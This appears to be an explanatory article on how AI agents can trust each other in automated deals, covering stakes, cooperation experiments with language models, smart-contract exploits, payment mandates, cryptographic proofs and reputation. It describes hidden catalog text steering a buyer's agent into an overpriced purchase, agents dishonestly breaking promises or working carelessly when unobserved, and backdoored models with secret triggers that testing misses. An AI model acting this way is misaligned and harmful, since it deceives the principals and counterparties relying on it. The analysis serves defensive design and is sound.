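A larger stake discourages careless work, but it can also increase the bribe a careless seller would offer the evaluator. Once an evaluator has found careless work, a seller with a $1,000 stake stands to lose $2,000, so it would gain by paying the evaluator any smaller sum to accept the work. With a $49,000 stake, it would gain by paying anything up to $50,000.

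One remedy is to make evaluators put up stakes as well. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer describes a system that assigns evaluators partly at random, so that the buyer can't choose a friendly one. It also requires a minimum stake and a waiting period, which make disposable evaluators harder to create. The developer notes that a corrupt evaluator has to lose more than it gains. If there is a 50% chance of exposing a corrupt decision, deterring a $2,000 bribe takes a $4,000 stake. Someone then has to judge the evaluator, and that person also needs evidence about the file.

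### Do agents cooperate when commitments bind?

The arithmetic of stakes assumes that agents respond to incentives. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether they do, in work for the machine-learning conference ICML. They told language models to maximize their own points in four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other player two.
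- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and whoever named it takes another $2 from the other player. Each does best by going $1 below the other, which leads them both down to $2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest, while the other decides whether to share the proceeds. Both earn 10 points if they cooperate, but a player who keeps everything earns 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.
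- **Public goods game.** Three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. Each earns 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider earns 2.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, and each model made more than 8,000 decisions. When the models played a game once with nothing to support cooperation, the five newer ones defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80% of the time.

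Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of support. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, each agent met new partners and saw their recent actions, and in one version it also saw the actions of those partners' earlier partners. With a mediator, agents could delegate their choice to a third party, which followed a plan that everyone had read, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, otherwise defect".

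With a contract, agents agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could make any defector pay the other player two points, so that defecting was no longer advantageous. For both mediators and contracts, every agent proposed a version and the group voted on which to use.

The researchers scored each result on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. They also simulated a market in which users gradually move to the models that earn the most. They could not run this simulation for reputation, because partners kept changing.

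| Support for cooperation | Average score, all models | Score after selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not available |
| Reputation, partners' own actions only | 0.32 | not available |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection for payoff eliminated cooperative models such as GPT-4o when the rules didn't include repetition, mediators or contracts. When any of these was added, selection favored models that cooperated with each other. The models mostly cited their own gain when explaining their choices. This is good evidence that selfish agents can cooperate when the rules reward it.

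In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, although universal defection is also stable. In practice, the agents used reputation poorly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts.

Contracts could also move money from one agent to another. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged only 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous, and a binding contract holds an agent even to bad terms.

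The evaluator problem doesn't arise in the games, because the contracts and mediators always apply correctly to what each player does. In the stake condition, this means p is 1 and q is 0. The scores therefore show how agents act under perfect enforcement, which the data-cleaning job doesn't have.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own contracts and compared terms written in code with terms in plain English. In their test, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. A player must give up a chip of a square's color to enter it, and each player starts with chips of only one of those colors, plus two green ones. Players earn 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over.

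Players could promise to pay for each other's moves later, but nothing forced them to do so. They could also negotiate one of three kinds of binding contract before the game. The first was a coded list of squares that each player would pay for, which the game enforced automatically. The second was a coded agreement to share points at the end. The third was in plain English. The game kept the whole negotiation, and a separate model judged whether each move fell under the agreement.

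These are the averages for six models on 80 boards. Joint reward is the players' combined score as a share of the maximum, and the last column counts only promises outside the binding contract:

| Contract | Joint reward | Both reached the goal | Unenforced promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 32% |
| Coded, pays for squares | 0.89 | 79% | 29% |
| Coded, shares points | 0.78 | 62% | 30% |
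| Plain English | 0.75 | 57% | 33% |

The contracts barely changed how often agents broke their other promises. The coded list of squares helped because agents made 38% fewer of those promises. Honesty also varied widely between models. Without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

The plain-English contracts did badly because agents relied on them too heavily, not because of the judge, which was wrong about only three of the 1,155 moves it approved. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 chips per player, so the players still had to trade. Those with plain-English contracts traded much less, often reasoning that the contract had already taken care of it. Both players reached the goal in 46% of these games, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with the coded list.

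When players could swap chips on the spot, the coded list raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. Binding promises help most when one side has to go first, as in the data-cleaning job. The agents also bargained poorly. On boards where only one player needed help, the coded list raised the weaker player's reward by 68%, while the stronger player gained nothing significant. Both studies used models less capable than today's, so the gaps between contract types may now be different.

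### When the code is wrong

A chip on a board is easy to describe in code. When the terms are more complicated, the code may differ from what its writers meant, and the program will still run as written.

The sample code in the draft job standard omits a check that the standard requires. When the buyer funds a job, it must state the price it expects, so that the program can reject the instruction if the seller has just raised the price. Without this check, if the seller raised the price from $1,000 to $1,500 moments before the buyer's instruction arrived, the program would take $1,500, provided the buyer had authorized it to draw that much.

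In another example from the standard, a buyer hires an agent to exchange one currency for another. The program passes the buyer's capital to the seller, who should then deposit the converted money. If the seller never does, the recovery steps return the buyer's service fee but not the capital.

The best-known dispute over such a flaw involved the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016, it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Investors could leave with their share, but the contract sent the money before it reduced the investor's balance. In June, an attacker wrote a program that triggered another withdrawal each time it received a payment. The balance hadn't changed yet, so the DAO kept paying, and the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into a separate fund.

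The DAO's published terms gave its code priority over any description of it. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the withdrawals were therefore legitimate. Most of the Ethereum community disagreed. The DAO's rules held the money in the separate fund for several weeks. In July the network adopted new software that moved it to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority thought this broke the ledger's central promise and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

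Programmers learned to guard against this flaw. Crapis and colleagues require protection against it, and their sample code marks a job as completed before it sends the money. The community's decision also showed that people would override a self-executing contract if the loss was large enough and enough of them agreed, so a seller who loses $1,000 to a faulty program can't expect the same treatment.

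Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange and lender that ran on smart contracts, lost money in 2022 even though its code did what it was designed to do. Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts there and used them to take opposite sides of a bet on the price of Mango's own token, MNGO. He bought enough of the thinly traded token on other exchanges to push its price up more than tenfold. Mango's program took its prices from those exchanges, so one account showed a large profit. Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million against it, and the price collapsed. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with the platform's token holders.

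Eisenberg said publicly that he had only used the platform as designed. In April 2024, a federal jury in New York convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, the trial judge threw out all three convictions. He rejected the wire fraud conviction because he found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango, which ran automatically and had no rules against what Eisenberg did. He set aside the other two because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, so that part of the ruling didn't decide whether the trades were illegal manipulation.

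The case suggests that a platform with no written rules can leave prosecutors with little evidence that a user deceived it, whatever courts eventually decide about automated deals in general. It offers limited support for the view that whatever the code permits is allowed. The program did not malfunction, but it relied on a market price, just as the job standard relies on an evaluator, and Eisenberg had enough money to change that price.

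AI agents are making flaws like these easier to find. Since 2025, several research groups have given agents the code of contracts that attackers had robbed. The agents built working attacks on a large share of them, and in some tests they also found unreported flaws in contracts still in use. Buyers and sellers can run the same search before they deploy a contract or put money into it. If a flaw turns up afterwards, only someone who has kept the power to change the contract can repair it, and they could also misuse that power.

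### Rigid terms and built-in arbitration

Even a contract written in flawless code may be too rigid. Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, argues that people use contracts for more than enforcement. They include terms no court would uphold, leave others vague on purpose, and often choose not to enforce terms they could enforce. Macaulay's purchasing agents, who expected to cancel orders freely whatever the law allowed, depended on such tolerance. A program that automatically enforces every term removes that tolerance.

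Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, adds that flexibility saves money. Parties to an ordinary contract can agree on a vague standard such as "reasonable care" without working out every case in advance, and can adjust the deal if circumstances change. A smart contract has to specify everything precisely at the start and is harder to change later. Sklaroff argues that these costs could exceed what automatic enforcement saves. AI agents can draft terms quickly, which weakens the argument about the cost of specifying them, but they can't foresee every case either.

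The draft job standard shows how this can hurt both sides. Suppose the seller has cleaned 90% of the dataset well and both sides would be happy with $900. The core program can only pay the full $1,000, less fees, or refund all of it. If the seller needs an extra day and the buyer doesn't mind, they still can't extend the deadline. Under the recommended settings, a stranger could trigger the refund as soon as the deadline passes.

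Defenders of smart contracts can reply that these are choices in one design. A program could let the buyer and seller divide the money in any way they both sign for, and bring in an arbiter only if they disagree. x402r, an extension of x402, already offers a version of this. It holds payments in escrow, gives buyers a period to request a refund, and sends contested cases to an arbiter.

Arbitration can also reduce the stake that a seller needs. The evaluator that catches 30% of careless work and wrongly rejects 5% of careful work required a stake of $1,000. If an arbiter overturns four out of five false rejections and upholds all the correct ones, the false rejection rate falls to 1% and a stake of about $724 is enough. A $50 arbitration fee would be affordable in a dispute over $1,000, but pointless for the ten-cent payments that make up most of today's traffic.

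With an arbiter, the contract no longer executes itself in the hard cases, and both sides depend on someone else's judgment. The arbiter also needs evidence of how the seller did the work, which the hash on the ledger doesn't provide.

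## What cryptography can prove about a counterparty

An arbiter needs evidence, and so do the two sides before they agree to a deal. Cryptography can supply some of it, so that neither side has to take the other's word. In the data-cleaning job, the seller wants to know that the buyer's principal approved the purchase and that the buyer can pay. The buyer wants to know that the seller used the model it promised and charged its usual rates.

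### Who approved the purchase

A signature from the buyer's agent shows only that someone used the agent's key. If the principal later claims that the agent had no authority to spend $1,000, the seller needs better evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides it through mandates, signed statements of what a principal has authorized.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for what it may pay. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. If the principal is away during the data-cleaning job, the process runs like this:

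1. The agent drafts open mandates, for example for a data-cleaning job costing at most $1,000 and ordered by tomorrow.
2. A screen that involves no language model shows these limits to the principal and obtains a signature. The mandates name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The seller sends a signed description of the job and its price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of this description.
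5. The seller checks the signatures, the hash and the limits on the purchase. The company that provides the payment credential checks the payment mandate. The agent then receives signed receipts.

The seller now has proof that the order fell within limits the principal approved, and the buyer has the seller's signature on the price and the description. Computers create and check such signatures in about a millisecond or less, so they add negligible delay.

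Mastercard has a similar system, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Fourez (2026) announced it in March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes three layers of signatures. The principal's credential lasts about a year, the limits for the agent last from 24 hours to 30 days, and the agent's final approval lasts about five minutes. Software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but product details such as brand and size are only informational. If a user asks for a tennis racket and balls for under $300 from a particular shop, software can reject a $301 bill or a different shop, but it can't check the quality of the racket.

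A valid mandate can also record a purchase that the principal never wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) identified 48 threats to AP2, eight of them serious, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system. The agent chooses what to sign after reading catalogs and messages that no mandate protects, so an attacker doesn't have to forge anything. A seller could hide text in its catalog that steers the buyer's agent to a $1,000 job when a $700 one would do, and every signature would still be valid.

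The seller also relies on the issuer of the principal's credential to ensure that the approval screen obtained real consent, according to AP2's *Agent Authorization*. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt failed, but a seller can't see what the agent has shown to other sellers. One remedy is a shared record of each mandate's status, which the card-standards body EMVCo has proposed, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

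*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) modeled AP2, x402 and two other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages that break a given rule. The paper found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. Each step of a transaction could be valid while the payment or the service no longer matched what the user had authorized. Adding the missing link between steps fixed each fault in the models.

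### Enough money, and nothing more

A verifiable credential is a signed digital statement that its holder can show to others, such as a bank's statement about an account. AP2 and Verifiable Intent use a format that lets the holder reveal only part of a credential. The issuer hashes each fact together with a random number and signs the list of hashes. The holder reveals the chosen facts with their random numbers, and anyone can recompute those hashes and check them against the signed list. If the facts were hashed without random numbers, a seller could uncover a hidden bank balance by hashing likely values until one matched.

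Even so, the buyer may not want to reveal its balance at all, since a seller that sees $80,000 in the account might ask for a higher price. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the bank would sign a commitment to the balance, a sealed value that hides the number and that the buyer can't change. To show that the balance *b* is at least $1,000, the buyer's software writes the difference in binary:

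b − 1,000 = d₀ + 2d₁ + 4d₂ + … + 2³¹d₃₁

To prove that its balance is at least $1,000, the buyer commits to each binary digit of the balance minus $1,000. It then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they give the right difference. The mathematical structure of the commitments lets the seller check this without opening them. If the balance were $900, the difference would be −100, which no set of zeros and ones can produce. A proof of this kind can be smaller than a kilobyte and take a few milliseconds to check.

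The seller still has to trust the bank, and the proof covers only the moment the bank signed. The buyer could show the same proof to ten sellers or spend the money an hour later. The proof is useful while the two sides negotiate, but the seller should not start work until the $1,000 is in escrow.

The software that produces and checks the proof also has to be correct. In 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common type of encryption. Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a proof of much better figures without any advance in quantum computing (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific result still stands.

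### Which model did the work

Suppose the seller promises to clean the data with a capable model but secretly uses a cheaper one. A signature on the file wouldn't reveal the switch. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a draft internet standard, notes that holding a key shows that someone controls a secret, not that a particular program is running.

An attestation is a signed statement, usually made by hardware, that identifies the program running on a machine. The manufacturer gives the processor a secret signing key. When a program starts in a protected area of memory, the processor computes a hash of the program and signs it. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program it expected. The program can also sign a hash of its output, which links the cleaned file to the machine. With attestation, the model still runs at close to normal speed.

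In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some hardware attestation. Several attacks used inexpensive equipment connected between the processor and its memory, and some recovered the keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can forge attestations about what a machine is running. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to stop such physical attacks. NVIDIA also lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope for its H100 chips, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A seller that owns the server has this physical access. If the seller rents a server from a cloud company instead, the buyer has to rely on that company to keep the seller away from the hardware.

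A proof of inference shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a multiplication is much easier than doing it. To check whether A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r*, multiply B by *r* and then A by the result, and compare the answer with C times *r*. If C is wrong anywhere, the two answers will almost certainly differ. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while the check takes about 300 million. Modern proof systems extend this idea so that the verifier needs only short commitments to the tables.

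The seller uses the model, the prompt and its record of the computation to produce a proof that links a committed model to the output, and the buyer receives that proof. The time needed to produce such proofs has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that handles a much larger model in less time on one graphics processor. FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic presented in November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), works with a model that has about 401 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them at a time. The speeds below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

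| System | Model | Measured proving speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | about 111 tokens a second, in batches | 18.8 MB |

The speeds are not directly comparable because Sable and FlashProve prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply. FlashProve's default setting checks only one token, and Solberg points out that a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one. However, FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret. Sable would leak them after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

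Both systems also require a version of the model that computes in whole numbers, because ordinary servers round differently from one run to the next. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time on a standard text sample. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The seller has to use the whole-number version for the job, because the proof does not cover the original.

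Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to run it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Proving 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 cents. If the data-cleaning job took a million tokens, split into pieces of that size, the proofs would cost about $16 and take a little over six hours on one processor. Proofs at this rate are affordable for a $1,000 job but not for most ten-cent purchases.

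In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove what ordinary servers compute without converting the calculations to whole numbers. So far this is much slower than proving the converted calculations, taking 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

Checking only part of the computation takes less computing power. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method in which the seller commits to the whole computation and then proves randomly chosen layers, the stages that make up a model. The paper reports one run, on a model with 70 billion weights. If a seller falsified one layer out of 80 and the buyer checked eight, the chance of catching it would be 10%. At that rate, a seller who could gain $500 by cheating would need a $4,000 stake to remove the incentive. A seller who swapped in a different model would be more likely to be caught, since almost every layer would change. The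 random choice has to come from a source that the seller can't predict or influence. Otherwise, the seller could keep adjusting its commitment until the check missed the false layer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* replaces the full proof with a spot check of the model's intermediate values. The seller can commit to all of them in 5.8 milliseconds. The check assumes that a different computation would produce noticeably different values, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a cryptographic proof.

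### One pricing rule for everyone

Buyers have reason to worry about personalized prices. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment in which personalized pricing raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Customers' total gains fell by 23%, although more than 60% of customers paid less.

A seller can prove that it fixed its pricing rule in advance. Suppose the rule is one cent per record. Before quoting any price, the seller combines the rule with a long random number and publishes a hash of the two. It signs each quote together with the details behind it, such as the number of records. Later it gives an auditor the rule and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash and the prices to check that they match. These steps take very little computing. If the seller wants to keep the rule secret even from the auditor, it can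 instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives the quoted price.

Proving that the seller applied the same rule to everyone is harder. A seller could publish two hashes and use a different rule for each group of customers, so buyers need a single public record to compare. The seller could also enter false details or leave some quotes out of the audit. A rule fixed in advance can still be unfair, for example by charging more to buyers in wealthy cities.

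Xie models what such proofs do to a bargain between two agents. The seller's principal promises to leave the buyer a share η of the value of the purchase, and the buyer's principal instructs its agent to insist on a share σ. Neither agent knows the true value, so the seller's agent uses its own estimate, m_S, and the buyer's agent uses m_B. They can trade only if the seller's price is no higher than the buyer's limit:

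(1 − η) m_S ≤ (1 − σ) m_B

Suppose both principals choose to leave the buyer 30% of the cleaned data's value. If the seller's agent values the data at $1,600, it will ask for $1,120. If the buyer's agent values it at $1,400, it will pay at most $980. They don't trade, even though careful work costs only $600 and both sides believe they are being fair. Proof that the seller followed its rule doesn't help, because the buyer disputes the estimate. Evidence for the seller's higher estimate might persuade the buyer's agent to raise its own and accept $1,120.

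Proof of the seller's rule helps when the buyer fears being exploited. In Xie's main numerical example, a purchase is worth either 1 or 3 units. A flexible seller may charge a high price that only optimistic buyers accept, while a restrained one charges a price that every buyer accepts. The buyer's principal can insist on a 25% share or settle for 5%. Without proof, the seller is flexible and the buyer's principal insists on 25%. When the seller can prove restraint, it becomes restrained and the buyer's principal settles for 5%, because the proof rules out the conduct both principals were guarding against. The seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099 before the cost of the proof.

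The buyer's half of this result is sensitive to the cost of a strict policy, which sometimes rejects good offers. Xie sets this cost at 0.223. Given the paper's payoffs, the buyer changes its policy only if the cost is between about 0.220 and 0.228. Below that range the buyer is always strict, and above it always lenient. The seller's change doesn't depend on this cost, but it does depend on an assumption that restraint earns five times as much future business when the seller can prove it.

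The model has no experimental data behind it yet, but it makes predictions that a controlled market could test:

- Proof that the seller followed its rule will reduce refusals that come from fear of cheating, but not refusals that come from disagreement about value.
- Principals will loosen their agents' limits only if the proof covers what worried them.
- Sellers will offer too little proof when most of the benefit goes to others, such as buyers who save on checking, and too much when it mainly helps them justify higher prices.

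### Correct computation, careless work

A data-cleaning job could pass every check so far and still produce a bad file. The principal approved the order, the buyer had the money, the seller charged its published rate, and a valid proof shows that model X produced the delivered file from input Y. But the model might have filled in missing street addresses with plausible guesses, which would make the file worth $200 instead of $1,400. The proof would still be valid because it covers how the file was computed, not whether it suits the buyer's purpose.

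A proof that includes the prompt is more useful because the buyer can see whether the seller asked the model for careful work. But it can't show that the model followed the prompt. It also doesn't cover work outside the model, such as calling a customer to confirm an address, and such work may account for much of the $600 cost of careful cleaning.

Cryptography can prove a file's quality only for properties that a program can test, such as the absence of duplicate records. A zero-knowledge proof lets the seller show that the file passes such a test without revealing the file before payment.

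The buyer can plant errors so that a program can test more of the seller's work. Suppose the buyer changes 20 correct records before sending the file and publishes a hash of the right answers. After delivery it reveals the answers, and a program counts how many planted errors the seller fixed. If careful work has a 90% chance of fixing each error and careless work has a 50% chance, a pass mark of 15 rejects about 98% of careless files and 1% of careful ones. The $1,000 fee is then enough to make careful work more profitable than careless work, even if the seller posts no stake.

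Planted errors work as a test only if they resemble the real ones. A seller that can recognize the planted errors will fix only those. The buyer could also cheat by marking wrong answers as right, so an arbiter may need to check the planted records after the buyer reveals them.

### Could anyone certify a disposition?

A buyer could rely on an agent for work that no program can test if the buyer knew the agent was inclined to work carefully even when nobody could check. Cryptography can already make certificates about a model hard to forge. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can prove that a secret model achieved a stated score on a test. A proof of inference could then show that the same model did the buyer's job, though the certificate's value depends on the test.

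The test would have to cover the whole agent, including its instructions and tools, because a model that is careful by default may skip steps when its principal tells it to spend no more than $100 on a job. The agent would also need a real chance to gain by cheating and no way to tell that it was being tested.

The number of trials needed is a smaller problem. An agent that cheats with probability *c* in each trial passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. A buyer who pays $1,000 in advance needs a more than two-thirds chance of careful work, so the cheating rate must be below one-third. Eight trials without cheating rule out a rate of one-third or more with 95% confidence, while ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 or more takes 2,995 trials.

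These figures assume that the agent behaves the same way on real jobs as in the trials, but a dishonest seller can build one that doesn't. In 2022, cryptographers proved that, under standard assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a model a secret trigger that no practical amount of testing will find. For example, an agent could work carelessly only when the job description contained a valid signature from the trainer's secret key, which testers couldn't forge.

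Inspecting a model's weights might reveal what tests miss. To convince buyers, inspectors would have to identify what inside the model makes it work carefully, show that changing this changes the model's behavior, and correctly predict how the model will act in untested situations. They would also have to try their method on models that others had secretly trained to cheat, so that buyers would know how often it is wrong. No current method meets this standard for large language models.

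An imperfect inspection could still be useful. Suppose it passes 95% of careful agents and 20% of careless ones. If half the agents that apply are careful, about 83% of those that pass will be careful, enough to justify paying in advance. But if only one in ten applicants is careful, the figure falls to about 35%. A certificate that attracts dishonest sellers could therefore become worthless even if the inspection stayed just as accurate.

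Proof of how a developer trained the model could make secret triggers harder to plant. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that a developer made limited adjustments to a model using declared data and rules. Each training step took about 17 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps in sequence would take nearly two days. A laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs of training to models with up to 13 billion weights. Someone would still have to examine the data and the original model, since proof that the developer used the declared data and rules doesn't show that the resulting agent is careful.

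Agents already have a place to publish such certificates, because the ERC-8004 standard includes a registry for checks of an agent's work (Shen, Zhang et al., *Web3 × AI Agents*, 2026). But until someone has a test worth certifying, a buyer's best evidence of an agent's disposition is how it treated earlier customers.

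## Reputation when identities are cheap

A record of past jobs gives buyers evidence about a seller. It also gives even a seller with no conscience a reason to be careful, because future buyers can read the record and stay away.

### What a good name is worth

In the prepaid data-cleaning job, the seller earns $400 by being careful and $900 by being careless. Suppose it can expect a series of these jobs. Each buyer finds out afterwards how good the work was, and nobody hires a seller with a careless job on its record.

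Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of the next job to the seller today, as a fraction of the present one. It is below 1 because the next job may never come, and because money later is worth less than money now. A seller that is always careful earns:

400 + 400δ + 400δ² + … = 400 / (1 − δ)

A careless seller earns $900 once and then nothing. Care therefore pays if 400 / (1 − δ) is at least 900, which requires δ to be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Agents finish jobs quickly, so for them δ depends mostly on the chance of getting another job.

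If δ is 0.9, the seller's future jobs are worth $3,600 to it today. They act like a stake, except that the seller built it up by working instead of depositing money.

Buyers don't always notice careless work. If they notice it with probability p, care pays when the expected loss of future business is at least the $500 that carelessness saves:

p × δ × 400 / (1 − δ) ≥ 500

δ has to be at least 0.81 when buyers notice 30% of careless jobs, and at least 0.93 when they notice 10%.

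Now let the seller come back under a new name. Suppose buyers always notice careless work, but a seller that starts over loses only C dollars of the value of its future business, counted from the next job. Carelessness then gains it $500 now and costs it δC, so care pays only if:

C ≥ 500 / δ

With δ at 0.9, the cost of starting over, C, has to be about $556. If a new name is free and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else, C is zero, and no amount of future business will make the seller careful.

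Buyers can make starting over costly by paying newcomers less. If they pay $444 for a first job instead of $1,000, a cheat who starts over loses $556. But buyers can't distinguish a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so the honest newcomer also gets $444. It loses $156 on its first careful job and makes that back on the second. A seller that expects only one job stays out of the market.

### Newcomers pay for the cheats

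In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that a loss of this kind is unavoidable when names are free. In their model, a large population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, and each player gets 1 point when both cooperate. In every round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up what each name has done before.

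If players can't change their names, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone cooperates, except against a player who broke the rule in the previous round. Under this rule, nearly everyone cooperates nearly all the time, even if players sometimes defect by mistake. The rule fails when players can change their names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and the others will cooperate with it again.

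A harsher rule would have everyone defect forever after a single defection. In theory this restores full cooperation, but one mistyped key or one troublemaker would then end cooperation for everyone.

What survives is a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Newcomers cooperate with veterans, while veterans often defect against them. Nobody wants to go through this twice, so veterans protect their names. The average payoff per round is close to:

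1 − α / (2 − α)

The population gets about 5% less than it would under full cooperation if 10% of players leave each round, and about 14% less if 25% leave.

Friedman and Resnick show that, in a large population where mistakes happen, no equilibrium does much better than one in which newcomers give up some of their gains to veterans. Veterans have to be enough better off than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start again, and this transfer is the least wasteful way to create that gap. The waste could be larger among AI agents, since an operator may create an agent for a handful of jobs and then delete it, which makes turnover high.

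Early online traders developed similar customs on their own. When strangers swapped cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation had to mail their card first and hope the other would reciprocate.

### A better name also attracts more to steal

A good reputation makes sellers more careful, but it also brings them more and larger jobs, which increases how much a dishonest seller can take. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both effects together. In the model, an agent has a reputation level F, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1. An agent with perfect ratings from only three customers has a high F and a low M.

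Together, F and M determine v, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in one period. The other quantities are:

- f, the fee an honest agent earns, as a share of v
- θ, the share of v that it can take by cheating
- κ, the stake it must post, as a share of v
- a, what it costs to lock up each dollar of stake for one period
- R, the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating
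- c, the cost of providing good service

In the current period, the two choices pay:

- Cheating: (θ − κ)v − R
- Honest work: fv − aκv − c

An honest agent then goes on building its reputation, while a cheat continues from a worse position, with a damaged name or a new one. If the agent cared only about the present and good service cost nothing, it would be tempted at some level of reputation unless the stake was at least:

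κ* = (θ − f − R / v_max) / (1 − a)

where v_max is the volume entrusted to an agent with a perfect, fully mature reputation. In the paper's numerical cases, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06, R is 0.05 and v_max is 1. If a is 0.03, the stake has to be about 61% of everything customers entrust to the agent.

An agent that cares about the future needs a smaller stake to keep it honest. The effect is easiest to see when reputations change very slowly and there is no stake. Suppose the discount factor, which Gatta and colleagues call β, is 0.9. Fees of 6% in every period, including the current one, are then worth 60% of one period's volume, while cheating yields 70% at once. Cheating therefore gains the agent an extra 10% of the volume, minus the cost of starting over, which doesn't depend on the volume. With the paper's numbers, the agent stays honest until its good reputation has brought its business to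 about 45% of the maximum, and above that it cheats.

Without a stake, temptation rises with reputation whenever:

θ > f / (1 − β)

If β is 0.95 instead, honest fees are worth 120% of one period's volume, and a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. If β is 0.9, a stake of 10% of volume is enough to keep the agent honest at every level of reputation. With that stake, the agent gains 60% of volume by cheating, while honest work is worth 57% after the cost of the stake. The difference of 3% of volume never covers the cost of starting over.

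Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically for reputations that change faster. The simple threshold gradually stops holding, and temptation may rise with reputation in one range and fall in another. Larger stakes still generally narrow the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable, as does making a cheater start again with no history. A cheater that keeps its old name has a worse score, but it also keeps the long history that made the name valuable.

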